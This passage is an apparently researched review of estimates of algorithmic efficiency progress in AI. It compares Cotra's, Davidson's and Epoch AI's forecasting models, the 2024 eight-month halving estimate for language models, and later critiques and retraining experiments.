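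Hobbhahn's median date was 2036, 16 years earlier than the 2052 median in Cotra's model, and the change in assumed model size mattered more than the faster algorithmic rate. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform ten times as much computation per second as a brain, while Hobbhahn assumed about a third as much as a brain. A smaller model needs less computation per training example and fewer examples, so Hobbhahn's assumption lowers the training requirement by nearly three OOM under the three neural-network hypotheses. Between 2025 and 2036, Hobbhahn's shorter halving time lowers the requirement by only about 0.6 OOM more than a halving time of two years would, and 1.2 OOM more than one of three years.

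The ceilings were not among Hobbhahn's main changes. If they stayed where Cotra had put them, the short-horizon hypothesis would reach its ceiling of 2 OOM in about ten years instead of 20. Faster progress would then bring the gains sooner without increasing their total.

Hobbhahn also objected to using a single fixed halving time for each hypothesis, which he thought made the results overconfident. He would have preferred a probability distribution that changes over time, but his revision kept the fixed halving times. To account for this and for other things the model leaves out, he made his personal forecast more spread out, with a median of 2041. By December 2023 he considered even the most aggressive version of his revision, with a median of 2032, too slow.

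Another set of inputs came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on existential risks. Some of the questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compared the answers with Cotra's values.

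One question was how much training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. The superforecasters' median answers imply a halving time of 1.6 years between those dates, slightly slower than the trend up to 2019. Forecasters who extended the trend gave higher numbers. The others expected progress to slow, partly because they thought developers were more interested in building very large models than efficient ones and might no longer work on this target.

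When Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, the median date moved to about 2090, even though algorithms improved faster in this version than in Cotra's. The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve only every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. Cotra had assumed 2 to 2.5 years for both. The superforecasters also expected the largest run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but Epoch AI's estimates were already above that when Hadshar wrote in July 2023.

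The forecasts of algorithmic progress are hard to compare directly because the superforecasters predicted progress on one narrow task up to 2030, while Cotra needed a rate for transformative AI up to 2100. Hadshar therefore also tried a version with an adjustment like Cotra's, which lengthened the halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years but hardly changed the results.

The ceilings are probably part of the reason. The tournament had no question about them, so Cotra's values stayed in the model. The highest ceiling, 5 orders of magnitude, takes about 27 years to reach if the halving time is 1.6 years and about 45 years if it is 2.7 years. In either case, algorithms have almost stopped improving by 2090. The superforecasters themselves gave transformative AI a probability of about 4% by 2070, far below the roughly 35% that Cotra's model gives with their inputs.

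### Progress that depends on research effort

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve with time, however many people work on them. Davidson's model makes progress depend on the amount of research. The full *Takeoff speeds report* uses a standard economic model in which algorithmic efficiency doubles r times whenever the total research done so far doubles:

growth of algorithmic efficiency = r × growth of cumulative research

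The growth rates here are continuous, so a rate of 25% means multiplying by e^0.25, or 1.28, each year.

To estimate r, Davidson divided the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research. The 16-month halving time on ImageNet corresponds to efficiency growth of 52% a year. For research, he used a dataset by Besiroglu, who had counted authors on machine-learning papers and weighted them by scientists' salaries in their countries. Adjusted for inflation, research on computer vision grew by about 20% a year from 2012 to 2020. This gives an r of about 2.5, which Davidson halved to 1.25 to stay consistent with Cotra, who had assumed about half the ImageNet rate.

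If research grows at 20% a year, an r of 1.25 makes algorithms 1.28 times as efficient each year. Davidson expected research to grow by 25% a year once governments and companies recognised how much money advanced AI could make, which raises the yearly multiple to 1.37. As a continuous rate, that is 31% a year, compared with about 28% for Cotra. The two forecasts are close because Davidson chose r to match Cotra's assumption.

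Davidson halved r for much the same reasons as Cotra, but he also saw a reason for a higher value. Some innovations save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so the compute needed for advanced AI may be falling faster than the compute needed for ImageNet. Using the original 2.5 would make his forecast about three years earlier.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he cited Epoch AI's faster figure of ten months for ImageNet and guessed that language models were improving at least as fast. The faster measurements led him to give more probability to very fast progress, but he left the central value of r at 1.25. His simulations allow r to vary from 0.8 to 5. If we repeat his division with the nine-month halving time, r is about 4.6, or 2.3 if we then halve the result.

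The research figures are also weak, because the number of authors is a poor guide to the number of full-time researchers, and many new authors are probably inexperienced. Davidson suspected that research had grown more slowly than the data showed. If so, each unit of research achieved more than he assumed, and r should be higher. For example, r would double if research had grown by 10% a year instead of 20%.

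Halving r has a larger effect once AI systems do the research. Suppose that they do all of it, the amount of hardware is fixed, and each doubling of efficiency lets developers run twice as many of them. With an r of 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.74 times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes 13% less time. With an r of 2.5, each doubling takes 34% less time than the one before. The calculation leaves out delays such as waiting for experiments to finish.

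Davidson's cautious guess was that AI research would already go about 1.3 times as fast by the time AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive work in the economy. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks. That is earlier than Cotra's date for transformative AI, although Davidson assumed a median training requirement ten times as high. Rising investment and automated research more than made up for the higher requirement and the slow initial rate.

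### Uncertain values for the rate and the ceiling

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model was the only one of the four to start from Erdil and Besiroglu's computer-vision estimate. It derives the training requirement by extrapolating a scaling law to the point where experts would need to read a great deal of a model's scientific writing to tell it from a human's. The first version based its estimate of algorithmic progress on a poll of Epoch AI's own researchers. In July 2023 Epoch AI replaced the poll with the computer-vision estimate, which it later put at 0.4 OOM a year, with an 80% interval of 0.24 to 0.78.

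The model multiplies this rate by an uncertain factor for how well progress in computer vision carries over to transformative AI. The factor, which also came from a poll of the staff, has a median of about 0.66, with 80% of the probability between about 0.35 and 1.24. This distribution gives about a 20% chance that progress towards transformative AI is faster than in computer vision. Multiplying the central values gives 0.27 OOM a year, or a halving time of about 14 months.

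Cotra made the same kind of adjustment, and hers was not much stronger. Her average halving time of 2.4 years is equivalent to multiplying the ImageNet rate, a halving every 16 months, by about 0.56. Davidson multiplied it by 0.5. If Epoch AI had applied its factor of 0.66 to the ImageNet rate, the halving time would have been two years, the shortest that Cotra used. Its faster rate therefore comes mainly from the new measurement. All three adjustments were judgment calls, because nobody had measured how well progress on ImageNet carries over to a transformative task. The Direct Approach at least includes that uncertainty in its forecast, as Hobbhahn had wanted.

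The model's technical appendix gives a different baseline, centred on 0.55 OOM a year. Epoch AI probably didn't update the appendix, since its baseline matches the original staff poll and its figures for spending growth match an earlier version. With the higher baseline, the halving time would be about ten months.

The ceiling is also uncertain, with a median of about 5.2 OOM of further progress from 2023 and 80% of the probability between about 2.2 and 12 OOM. At the central rate, algorithms would take almost 20 years to gain 5.2 OOM, so the ceiling has little effect on the model's median date for transformative AI, which is 2029. The ceiling matters more for the late dates, since the model gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2084 or not at all. The early median also depends on the scaling-law requirement and on spending that grows faster than Cotra assumed, so algorithms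 alone don't account for it.

Later work by Davidson left even more room for progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), which he co-wrote, assumes that 6 to 16 OOM of efficiency gains would remain after AI takes over AI research, more than any of Cotra's ceilings allowed for the whole century. The paper's median for r is 1.2, almost the same as the value Davidson reached in 2023 by halving the ImageNet result.

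## The 2024 estimate for language models: a halving every eight months

Until 2024, forecasters who wanted a measured rate of algorithmic progress usually had to take one from image classifiers and guess how well it applied to other kinds of AI. In March of that year, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and six co-authors, most of them at Epoch AI, released a preprint on language models. They estimated a halving time of about eight months, or nearly a threefold gain a year. They followed the method Erdil and Besiroglu had used on ImageNet, collecting published results and fitting one equation to all of them. The version they later published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has the same eight-month estimate but a much wider interval.

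### Two hundred models and three benchmarks

Ho and colleagues chose perplexity as their measure of performance because researchers had reported it for a decade. Perplexity equals e^L, where L is the model's loss per token, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. The three benchmarks were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, and Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text.

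The researchers found about 410 models in 226 papers and tested 25 models themselves. For about 231 models, they had all the data the equation requires, including publication date, number of parameters and training set size. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers wouldn't dominate the result, which removed several dozen more models.

Most of these models are small by recent standards. Of the models whose training compute Ho and colleagues knew, about 80% used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, while the largest training runs of 2023 used about 10²⁵. Data from before 2017 are sparse.

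### A scaling law that changes with the year

The starting point is a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla. It has separate terms for the size of the network and the amount of training text. Ho and colleagues let a given amount of either become more valuable as algorithms improve:

L = E + A ÷ N_eff^α + B ÷ D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

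D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

The symbols have these meanings:

- L is the loss per token on the benchmark, and E is the floor that no model can get below.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training set.
- N_eff and D_eff are the effective parameters and effective data, the amounts that would give the same loss with the algorithms of the reference year Y₀.
- Y is the date of publication in years, including fractions.
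- g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency.
- α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as the network or the training set grows, and A and B set the size of the two terms.

If g_D is 0.7, for example, a training set of fixed size is worth e^0.7, or about twice, as much each year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so halving the data needed also halves the compute, and so does halving the parameters needed. The two growth rates therefore add up:

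halving time in years = ln 2 ÷ (g_N + g_D)

The fit estimates the effect of one year on each term, α_year and β_year, and dividing these by α and β gives the growth rates g_N and g_D. In the NeurIPS version, α_year is −0.001 and α is 0.083, so parameter efficiency hardly changes. For the data term, β_year is 0.038 and β is 0.030, which gives a growth rate of 1.27, or about 3.5-fold a year. The resulting halving time is between six and seven months. Ho and colleagues also refitted the equation to 100 random resamples of their data, and the median halving time was 6.1 months.

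By these estimates, practically all the progress came from better use of data, whereas in the ImageNet fit almost none did. The contrast means little, because small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain to parameters, as Ho warns in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Resamples that give a high α_year tend to give a low β_year, so the data can't separate the two effects, but the estimate of their combined effect is more stable.

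### Choosing among 90 candidates

This exact equation does not follow from theory. Algorithms might improve only the use of data, advance at different speeds on different benchmarks, or change the exponents α and β instead of the effective amounts. So Ho and colleagues tried 15 versions of the equation, each with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that pulls poorly supported coefficients towards zero.

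They compared the 90 candidate equations by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each equation, they removed one language model from the dataset, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the missing model's loss, then repeated this for every model. An equation with too many free coefficients does badly on this test because it matches the quirks of the models it was fitted to.

The version they preferred has separate values of A and B for each benchmark but the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It also sets the floor E to zero, because the data give no good estimate of it. It explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Its average squared error is 0.047, compared with 0.063 for the same equation without a year effect, so the publication date helps predict how good a model is.

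A version with a separate rate for each benchmark had a slightly lower error, 0.042, but Ho and colleagues did not choose it because they wanted a single rate and fewer coefficients. Of the 15 versions, 13 had errors between 0.042 and 0.048, so they could use the test to reject poor equations but not to choose among the rest.

They also tried an equation that uses total compute in place of N and D, which would have suited forecasters better. It predicted poorly and gave halving times of only one to five months. The problem is that the equation treats a one-parameter network trained on 10²⁴ tokens as equal to a network with 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹² tokens.

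### How 5 to 14 months became 2 to 22 months

The preprint's abstract gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In the NeurIPS abstract, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Lowering the confidence level should make an interval narrower, so the uncertainty grew by more than the two ranges suggest.

Much of the change comes from quoting a different interval. The preprint's 5 to 14 months describes the preferred equation alone and takes for granted that this equation is right. The later interval pools different versions of the equation, so it also covers doubt about which one to use. The preprint already contained a pooled interval, but not in its abstract. A footnote in the NeurIPS version allows a comparison on equal terms:

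| Result | Preprint | Yearly gain | NeurIPS version | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation, median | 8.4 months | 2.7× | 6.1 months | 3.9× |
| Preferred equation, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 1.8× to 6.3× | 2.4 to 14.8 months | 1.8× to 32× |
| Pooled equations, median | 7.8 months | 2.9× | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
| Pooled equations, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 months | 1.6× to 256× | 0.9 to 24.6 months | 1.4× to about 10,000× |

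Ho and colleagues had also rechecked their data, corrected errors, and changed how they pooled the candidates. The preprint combined the ten best-scoring candidates, which could include the same equation several times with different regularisation. The NeurIPS version includes each equation only once, at its best setting. Whitfill later found a bug in the code, but Ho reports that it made little difference to the results.

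The headline estimate remained eight months because it is now based on the pooled median of 7.5 months. The preferred equation alone would have supported one of six months.

A halving time of 22 months is a gain of 1.46-fold a year, and one of two months is a gain of 64-fold a year. Over nine years these come to about 30-fold and more than 10¹⁶-fold. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end and say they report it for transparency, so the slow end is more informative. It is close to the two years, or 1.41-fold a year, that Cotra assumed for her medium-horizon, long-horizon and Evolution hypotheses, and the 95% interval just includes two years. The three years or more that she assumed for the other hypotheses lie outside both intervals. A measurement on Wikipedia text also can't show whether she was right to expect slower progress on a transformative task.

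As a simpler check, Ho and colleagues took an older model, found later ones with about the same loss and plotted how much compute each had used. The NeurIPS version reports two such comparisons, both showing slower progress than its central estimate. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months, and for a later model called ALiBi it halved every 16.6 months. The preprint had 14.9 months for Megatron-LM but only 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for DeepMind's Gopher. The main result doesn't rely on this method because each trend line is based on a handful of models and the answer depends heavily on which model is the target.

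### The total gain and the part that compute played

Extended from 2014 to 2023, the pooled estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient. The total is sensitive to small changes in the rate, and a halving time of exactly eight months would make it about 12,000. Nobody has observed a saving that large. Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They did not expect to, because an early researcher would have had to train a very large model with the methods of the time. They caution against concluding that a tiny model with every modern technique could match a huge older one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later tested the total experimentally.

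Ho and colleagues could estimate the contribution of one innovation, the Transformer, because their data included 103 Transformers and 127 other models. They added a factor to the equation that lowers the loss of every Transformer by the same proportion, and estimated the reduction at 5.4%. Because loss falls slowly with compute, an older design would need about 9.6 times the compute to reach the same loss, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. That is about 23% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or roughly two years of progress.

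The figure might have been higher if the test had used longer passages, since Transformers make better use of distant context. Ho and colleagues tried to measure progress among non-Transformer designs alone, but the result was too noisy to use. The data therefore can't show whether algorithms would have kept improving at a similar pace without the Transformer.

They calculated Chinchilla's saving directly from scaling laws. Developers had been following Kaplan and colleagues' advice, which favoured very large networks and comparatively little text. GPT-3, for example, was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. The DeepMind researchers found that a smaller network trained on more text reaches a lower loss for the same compute. According to the NeurIPS version, this reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion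 parameters. The preprint gave factors of 1.75 and 4.

In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI still equates Chinchilla with 8 to 16 months of progress, consistent with the older calculation. The revised factors and a halving time of 7.5 months give about 2.5 to 5 months. In both calculations the saving grows with the size of the training run, so a developer who adopted the method and then scaled up would gain efficiency without another new idea.

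Compute contributed more than algorithms over the period. Ho and colleagues estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold while algorithms gained 22,000-fold, so compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. They also took particular pairs of models and broke down the improvement from one to the other by source, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for ImageNet. By this method, compute and data account for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%.

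The share for algorithms is smaller in later pairs. It is 44% from a recurrent network of 2012 (an older design that reads text one token after another) to an improved one of 2016, but only 7% from an early Transformer of 2018 to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think the share fell because spending on compute rose so quickly, so the fall isn't evidence that algorithmic progress slowed. They also tested for a change of pace by allowing different halving times before and after a cutoff year. For each cutoff from 2016 to 2020, progress was faster in the later period. The difference was very large for the 2017 cutoff but small for the others, and they don't consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. The test would probably have missed a modest change in either direction.

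### What the measurement includes and leaves out

The dataset mixes models that were trained and tested in different ways. Newer models often split words into smaller pieces, which in one older network lowered perplexity by about 30% without any other change. Longer context also lowers loss, each year by roughly 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress does. The gain from longer context could itself count as algorithmic progress, since much of the work on algorithms aimed to make long contexts practical.

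Ho and colleagues answer that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, more than changes in testing could plausibly produce year after year. They also repeated the analysis with several corrections:

| Change to the analysis | Median halving time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add a floor to the loss | 5.4 months | 2.4 to 10.8 (90%) |
| Allow for vocabulary size | 5.5 months | 2.6 to 11.8 (90%) |
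| Use only models that trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text | 5.7 months | 1.7 to 12.6 (90%) |
| Allow for similarity between models from the same paper | 4.5 months | 1.5 to 9.9 (90%) |
| Count every pass through the training text | 3.0 months | 0.9 to 22.0 (95%) |

These checks make it unlikely that any one of these details produced the result. They don't test a problem that affects the whole dataset.

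The last row matters for forecasts in FLOP. In the main analysis, D counts each token once, even if the network went through the text many times. Some papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes, and for their models 6 × N × D is far below the computation used. Counting every pass halves the median, but Ho and colleagues distrust that version because a model learns less from each repetition. When they discounted later passes, and assumed a single pass where a paper gave no number, the median was 5.8 months.

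The equation also doesn't distinguish better algorithms from better data. In one reconstruction of a small GPT-3, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data, without enlarging it, lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. At 10% a year, that drop equals three to four years of measured progress. Forecasts define algorithmic progress broadly enough to include better data, but training on Wikipedia helps a model predict Wikipedia and may do much less for the tasks that would make AI transformative. Ho and colleagues expect the problem to affect few of their models, mainly those from around the time of GPT-2, whose training data left Wikipedia out.

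On the other hand, the estimate may understate progress because it covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out fine-tuning, prompts that lead a model to reason step by step, and other later improvements, which can raise a model's abilities considerably with little extra compute.

The estimate also does not show how long the pace will last. The integer-programming record was a halving every 13 months, but the preprint's survey of other fields includes a later comparison of programs from about 2001 and 2020 that found only a 50-fold gain from algorithms, or a halving roughly every 40 months. That figure covers only problems that both generations of programs could solve, and so leaves out the many that only the newer ones could.

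### Whitfill's objection

The equation treats all models published on the same day as having equally good algorithms. This exposes it to the selection bias that Whitfill describes, which arises when laboratories choose their data and compute based on how good their algorithms are. To judge the size of the bias, Whitfill used experiments in which researchers had varied the data but kept the algorithms fixed, which prevents this selection.

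In the experiments, β, the exponent on data, was about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues had found about 0.04. Data efficiency grows at a rate of β_year ÷ β, so an exponent nine times too small makes that rate look nine times too high.

This factor of nine applies to the yearly growth rate, so it changes the total gain by far more than ninefold. Dividing the rate by nine lengthens the halving time from eight months to six years and reduces the gain since 2014 from 22,000-fold to about threefold. Progress would then have been slower than Cotra's forecast assumed under any of her hypotheses.

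That conclusion is hard to believe. Hernandez and Brown's translation comparison, which uses no fitted exponent, shows a 61-fold reduction in training compute in three years. Whitfill's own equations also cast doubt on the factor of nine. They show that the selection that lowers β also raises β_year, and that this effect is larger when training sets grow faster. If the true exponent were 0.37, correcting both numbers would imply that algorithms got worse if training sets grew by more than about 12% a year. Training sets grew much faster than that, and algorithms did not get worse.

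So something other than selection must explain much of the gap. Ho and colleagues suggest the limited range of their data, because scaling laws with high and low exponents have similar slopes at the model sizes they mostly studied. The floor E may matter too. The experimental exponent describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove, but the preferred equation has no floor, so its exponents describe the whole loss. If the removable part were a ninth of the total, an exponent of 0.37 would look like 0.04. Omitting the floor would also shrink β_year by about the same factor, so the estimated rate of progress would hardly change. Ho and colleagues doubt this explanation because adding a floor to their equation hardly changed the exponents, but they also say that they cannot estimate the floor well from their data.

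Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and notes that the two sets of results could differ for many reasons. The simulations are a better guide to how large the bias could be. In them, moderate selection made progress look two to three times too fast or too slow. Even an error of that size could move the halving time from eight months to between 16 and 24, the range from the ImageNet retraining study's estimate to Cotra's fastest assumption.

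In 2026 Ho accepted that the assumption of equal quality is false and called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks the compute needed falls several-fold a year, because different methods and case studies, some of them on newer models, all point to fast progress. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the estimates Ho collected all come from observing models that laboratories chose to build, so they could share the same bias. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper, reduced the problem by measuring the effect of compute only among models with the same training recipe.

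### The estimate in official reports

The estimate also appears in the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence for policymakers. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the experts on its advisory panel. The report gave the halving time as eight months, rounded the yearly gain to threefold, and projected a 27-fold improvement by the end of 2026, which is three years at that rate. Over the same three years, the ends of the NeurIPS interval would give improvements of threefold and 260,000-fold.

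Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition, again cite a threefold gain and add that studies can't rule out rates from twofold to sixfold. That range fits the preprint's interval of 5 to 14 months (5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year), not the published interval of 1.46-fold to 64-fold. The difference at the slow end is modest, but a reader of the report would not learn that the published interval extends almost to a halving time of two years.

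According to the same passage, progress at the upper bound of current estimates could let developers match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But over four years, sixfold yearly progress would reduce the compute needed about 1,300-fold. A 10- to 100-fold reduction corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold, from the bottom of the report's range to just above its central estimate.

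## Retraining old and new models: gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues calculated the 22,000-fold total from a fitted trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and six co-authors, tests that total by experiment. The researchers, one of whom also worked on the 2024 estimate, trained old and new designs and measured how much compute each needed. They released the paper in November 2025 and revised it in November 2026.

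### Removing innovations from a small Transformer

They began with ablations, experiments that remove an innovation from a modern model to see how much worse it gets. They trained small Transformers on web text and replaced newer components with older ones. The components they changed included the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters), the layers that keep signals at a stable size, the encoding of word order, and the learning-rate schedule. For each innovation they calculated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute a model would need to perform as well without it.

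Each innovation on its own gave a gain of less than fourfold. The Adam optimiser and a newer arrangement of the stabilising layers each saved roughly a factor of two, and most other changes saved much less. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but removing the innovations together showed a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. The likely reason is that parts from the same period work better together, so an old part does more damage in a modern model than it does alongside other old parts. A forecaster who multiplies the savings from separate papers will therefore overstate the total.

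The researchers took three more gains from other people's work: twofold for mixture of experts (a design in which each token passes through only part of the network), threefold for better training data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold in small models. The 22,000-fold estimate is more than 200 times larger.

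### Savings that grow with the training run

Some innovations might save little in small runs but a great deal in large ones. Suppose that the loss above the floor falls as a · C^(−p) for an older design and as b · C^(−q) for a newer one, where C is training compute. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the older design's compute gives the gain:

compute-equivalent gain = (a ÷ b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

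If the exponents p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain grows with compute, even if nobody improves the newer design further.

To estimate the exponents, Gundlach and colleagues trained three designs at eight sizes each. The oldest was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of recurrent network before the Transformer. The other two were a "retro" Transformer without four later refinements and a modern Transformer. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 11.2 million. The team put the same effort into tuning each design's learning rate.

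The curves for the modern and retro Transformers have almost the same slope, and changing the optimiser hardly affects it. The LSTM's curve is noticeably flatter. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from the first version of the paper, the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 28-fold at 10¹⁷, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute.

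Extending the first version's curves to the training runs of 2017 gives a gain of about 91-fold, against 61-fold in Hernandez and Brown's translation comparison, where the older system was also an LSTM. The paper attributes a 60-fold gain to Ho and colleagues, but their NeurIPS version gives 9.6-fold for Transformers compared with all the other designs in the data. The experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which may have understated the Transformer's advantage.

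The other scale-dependent gain comes from training smaller networks on more text, as the Chinchilla paper recommended. The researchers calculated this gain without new training runs, by assuming that DeepMind's scaling law is correct and that developers had previously divided compute between parameters and text exactly as Kaplan and colleagues advised. Under their formula, the change reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 7 at 10²³.

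Actual developers probably wasted less compute than this. For a run the size of GPT-3's (about 3 × 10²³ FLOP), the assumed advice implies 0.2 training tokens per parameter, but GPT-3 used 1.7. This helps explain why the formula gives larger savings than Ho and colleagues' factors of 1.25 to 1.6.

### The total for 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the size of a frontier training run in 2023.

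| Source of the gain | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 725× | 352× |
| Chinchilla's rebalancing | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total | about 6,930× | about 3,360× |

The last factor roughly equals the combined gain from the four refinements to the Transformer (1.3-fold together) and mixture of experts (twofold). The revision halves the total because it halves the LSTM factor, which depends most on the slopes the researchers fitted. Their largest runs took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so they had to extend the curves by nearly five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, lowering the exponent in the gain formula by 0.06 halves the result.

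The revised version gives a sensitivity range of 485-fold to 35,860-fold for the total. The 22,000-fold estimate is within that range, so the experiments don't rule it out.

The LSTM's slope is also the hardest to check, because the researchers found very little work on scaling LSTMs. The Transformer's exponent of 0.094 agrees with an earlier study that found 0.092 to 0.106. Better settings might have let the LSTMs scale well enough to narrow the gap. In a similar case, researchers long thought that an older optimiser was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a study found that the right settings removed most of the difference.

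The 3,360-fold total is 81% of 22,000-fold on a logarithmic scale, leaving a factor of 6.5. It excludes the gains from better data (threefold) and tokenisation (1.6-fold). If those gains carried over in full, the total would be about 16,000-fold, but they might not, because the separate gains multiplied poorly in the ablations.

### Comparing yearly rates over the same period

The paper also compares its total with the 2024 estimate as yearly rates, but the two rates cover different periods. At the 2024 estimate's rate of 2.83-fold a year, a halving time of eight months, algorithms become 22,000 times as efficient in about 9.6 years, but the paper describes that gain as progress over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. The paper's own rate in its first version, 2.23-fold a year, spreads a 6,930-fold gain over the full 11 years. Comparing 2.23 with 2.83 therefore overstates the difference.

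| Total gain | Per year over 11 years | Halving time | Per year over 9 years | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000× | 2.48× | 9.2 months | 3.04× | 7.5 months |
| 6,930× | 2.23× | 10.3 months | 2.67× | 8.5 months |
| 3,360× | 2.09× | 11.3 months | 2.46× | 9.2 months |
| 60× (small models, first version) | 1.45× | 22 months | 1.58× | 18 months |

The nine-year columns match the 2014–2023 period that Ho and colleagues used. Replacing 22,000-fold with 3,360-fold lengthens the halving time by only about two months over either period. The experiments therefore support a rate for large training runs well above any that Cotra assumed.

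Progress in small models was much slower, with a halving time of 18 to 22 months, close to Cotra's fastest assumption of two years. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* later estimated a similar rate of about 1.6-fold a year at fixed data and model size.

### Why the older model in the comparison matters

If gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on which older design the researcher uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers of the same design, each with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary "dense" Transformers, in which every token passes through the whole network.

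The 63% comes from the growth of compute. The researchers assume that frontier compute grows 4.2-fold a year. If the gain over LSTMs is proportional to C^0.34, it grows by a factor of 4.2^0.34, or 1.63, each year. If compute only doubled each year, the same designs would yield 27% yearly progress, and if compute stayed constant, they would yield none.

The example gives zero only if mixture of experts saves the same factor of compute at every scale, which now looks doubtful. Forethought cites two later studies. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, but in both the gain increases with compute. If it does, the imaginary developer would also show some progress against dense Transformers without having invented anything.

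Forecasts such as Cotra's and Davidson's start from an estimate of the compute that training would require with 2020 algorithms. The leading language models were already Transformers by then, so the estimate includes the 352-fold saving over LSTMs. A forecaster who reduces the requirement by that factor counts the saving twice.

Of the gains the paper counts, only Chinchilla's rebalancing and "everything else" could lower a 2020 compute requirement. Together they could lower it at most 9.6-fold by 2023, and the limit is an upper bound because some of the refinements predate 2020. A 9.6-fold reduction over three years is a halving roughly every 11 months. But more than half of that reduction, on a logarithmic scale, comes from Chinchilla's rebalancing, a one-time correction of a mistake in how developers divided their compute.

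### Byrnes's case that the eight-month figure is an artefact

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, builds on the first version's results to argue that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of Epoch AI's method. In his example, developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only make them larger until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, the method would show an extra tenfold gain over those seven years, even though nobody improved an algorithm after 2018.

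Byrnes then makes his own rough tally of improvements to the basic training method. Excluding the Transformer and Chinchilla, he puts the total since 2018 at probably less than tenfold, or around 30% a year. At that rate, the compute needed for training would halve about every two and a half years, almost exactly the average that Cotra assumed.

The match gives Cotra only limited support. Byrnes put longer contexts, better data and training after pre-training into separate categories, while forecasts usually count better data as algorithmic progress. He also says he has no experience of training language models, and he raised the tally from three-to-fivefold to tenfold after readers commented on an earlier draft.

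Several commenters disagreed with him. One doubted that Epoch AI's method would produce the error, because the dataset contains many models from after 2018 with different dates and amounts of compute. If newer models were no better than older ones trained with the same compute, the fit should show no progress among them. But the commenter conceded that date and compute rise together so closely that the results are very noisy.

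This is a good objection to Byrnes's example as he states it, because a dataset made up only of identical Transformers would show no effect of the year. But Ho and colleagues' data also include LSTMs and other older designs, and their preferred equation uses the same exponents for all of them, so an advantage that grows with compute can appear as an effect of the calendar year. Their cross-validation does little to rule this out, since it could hardly distinguish between most of the candidate equations. Byrnes replied that he was accusing Epoch AI only of using a procedure whose result is easy to misunderstand, not of making a mistake. He added that Ho had since endorsed the main point about scale-dependent gains.

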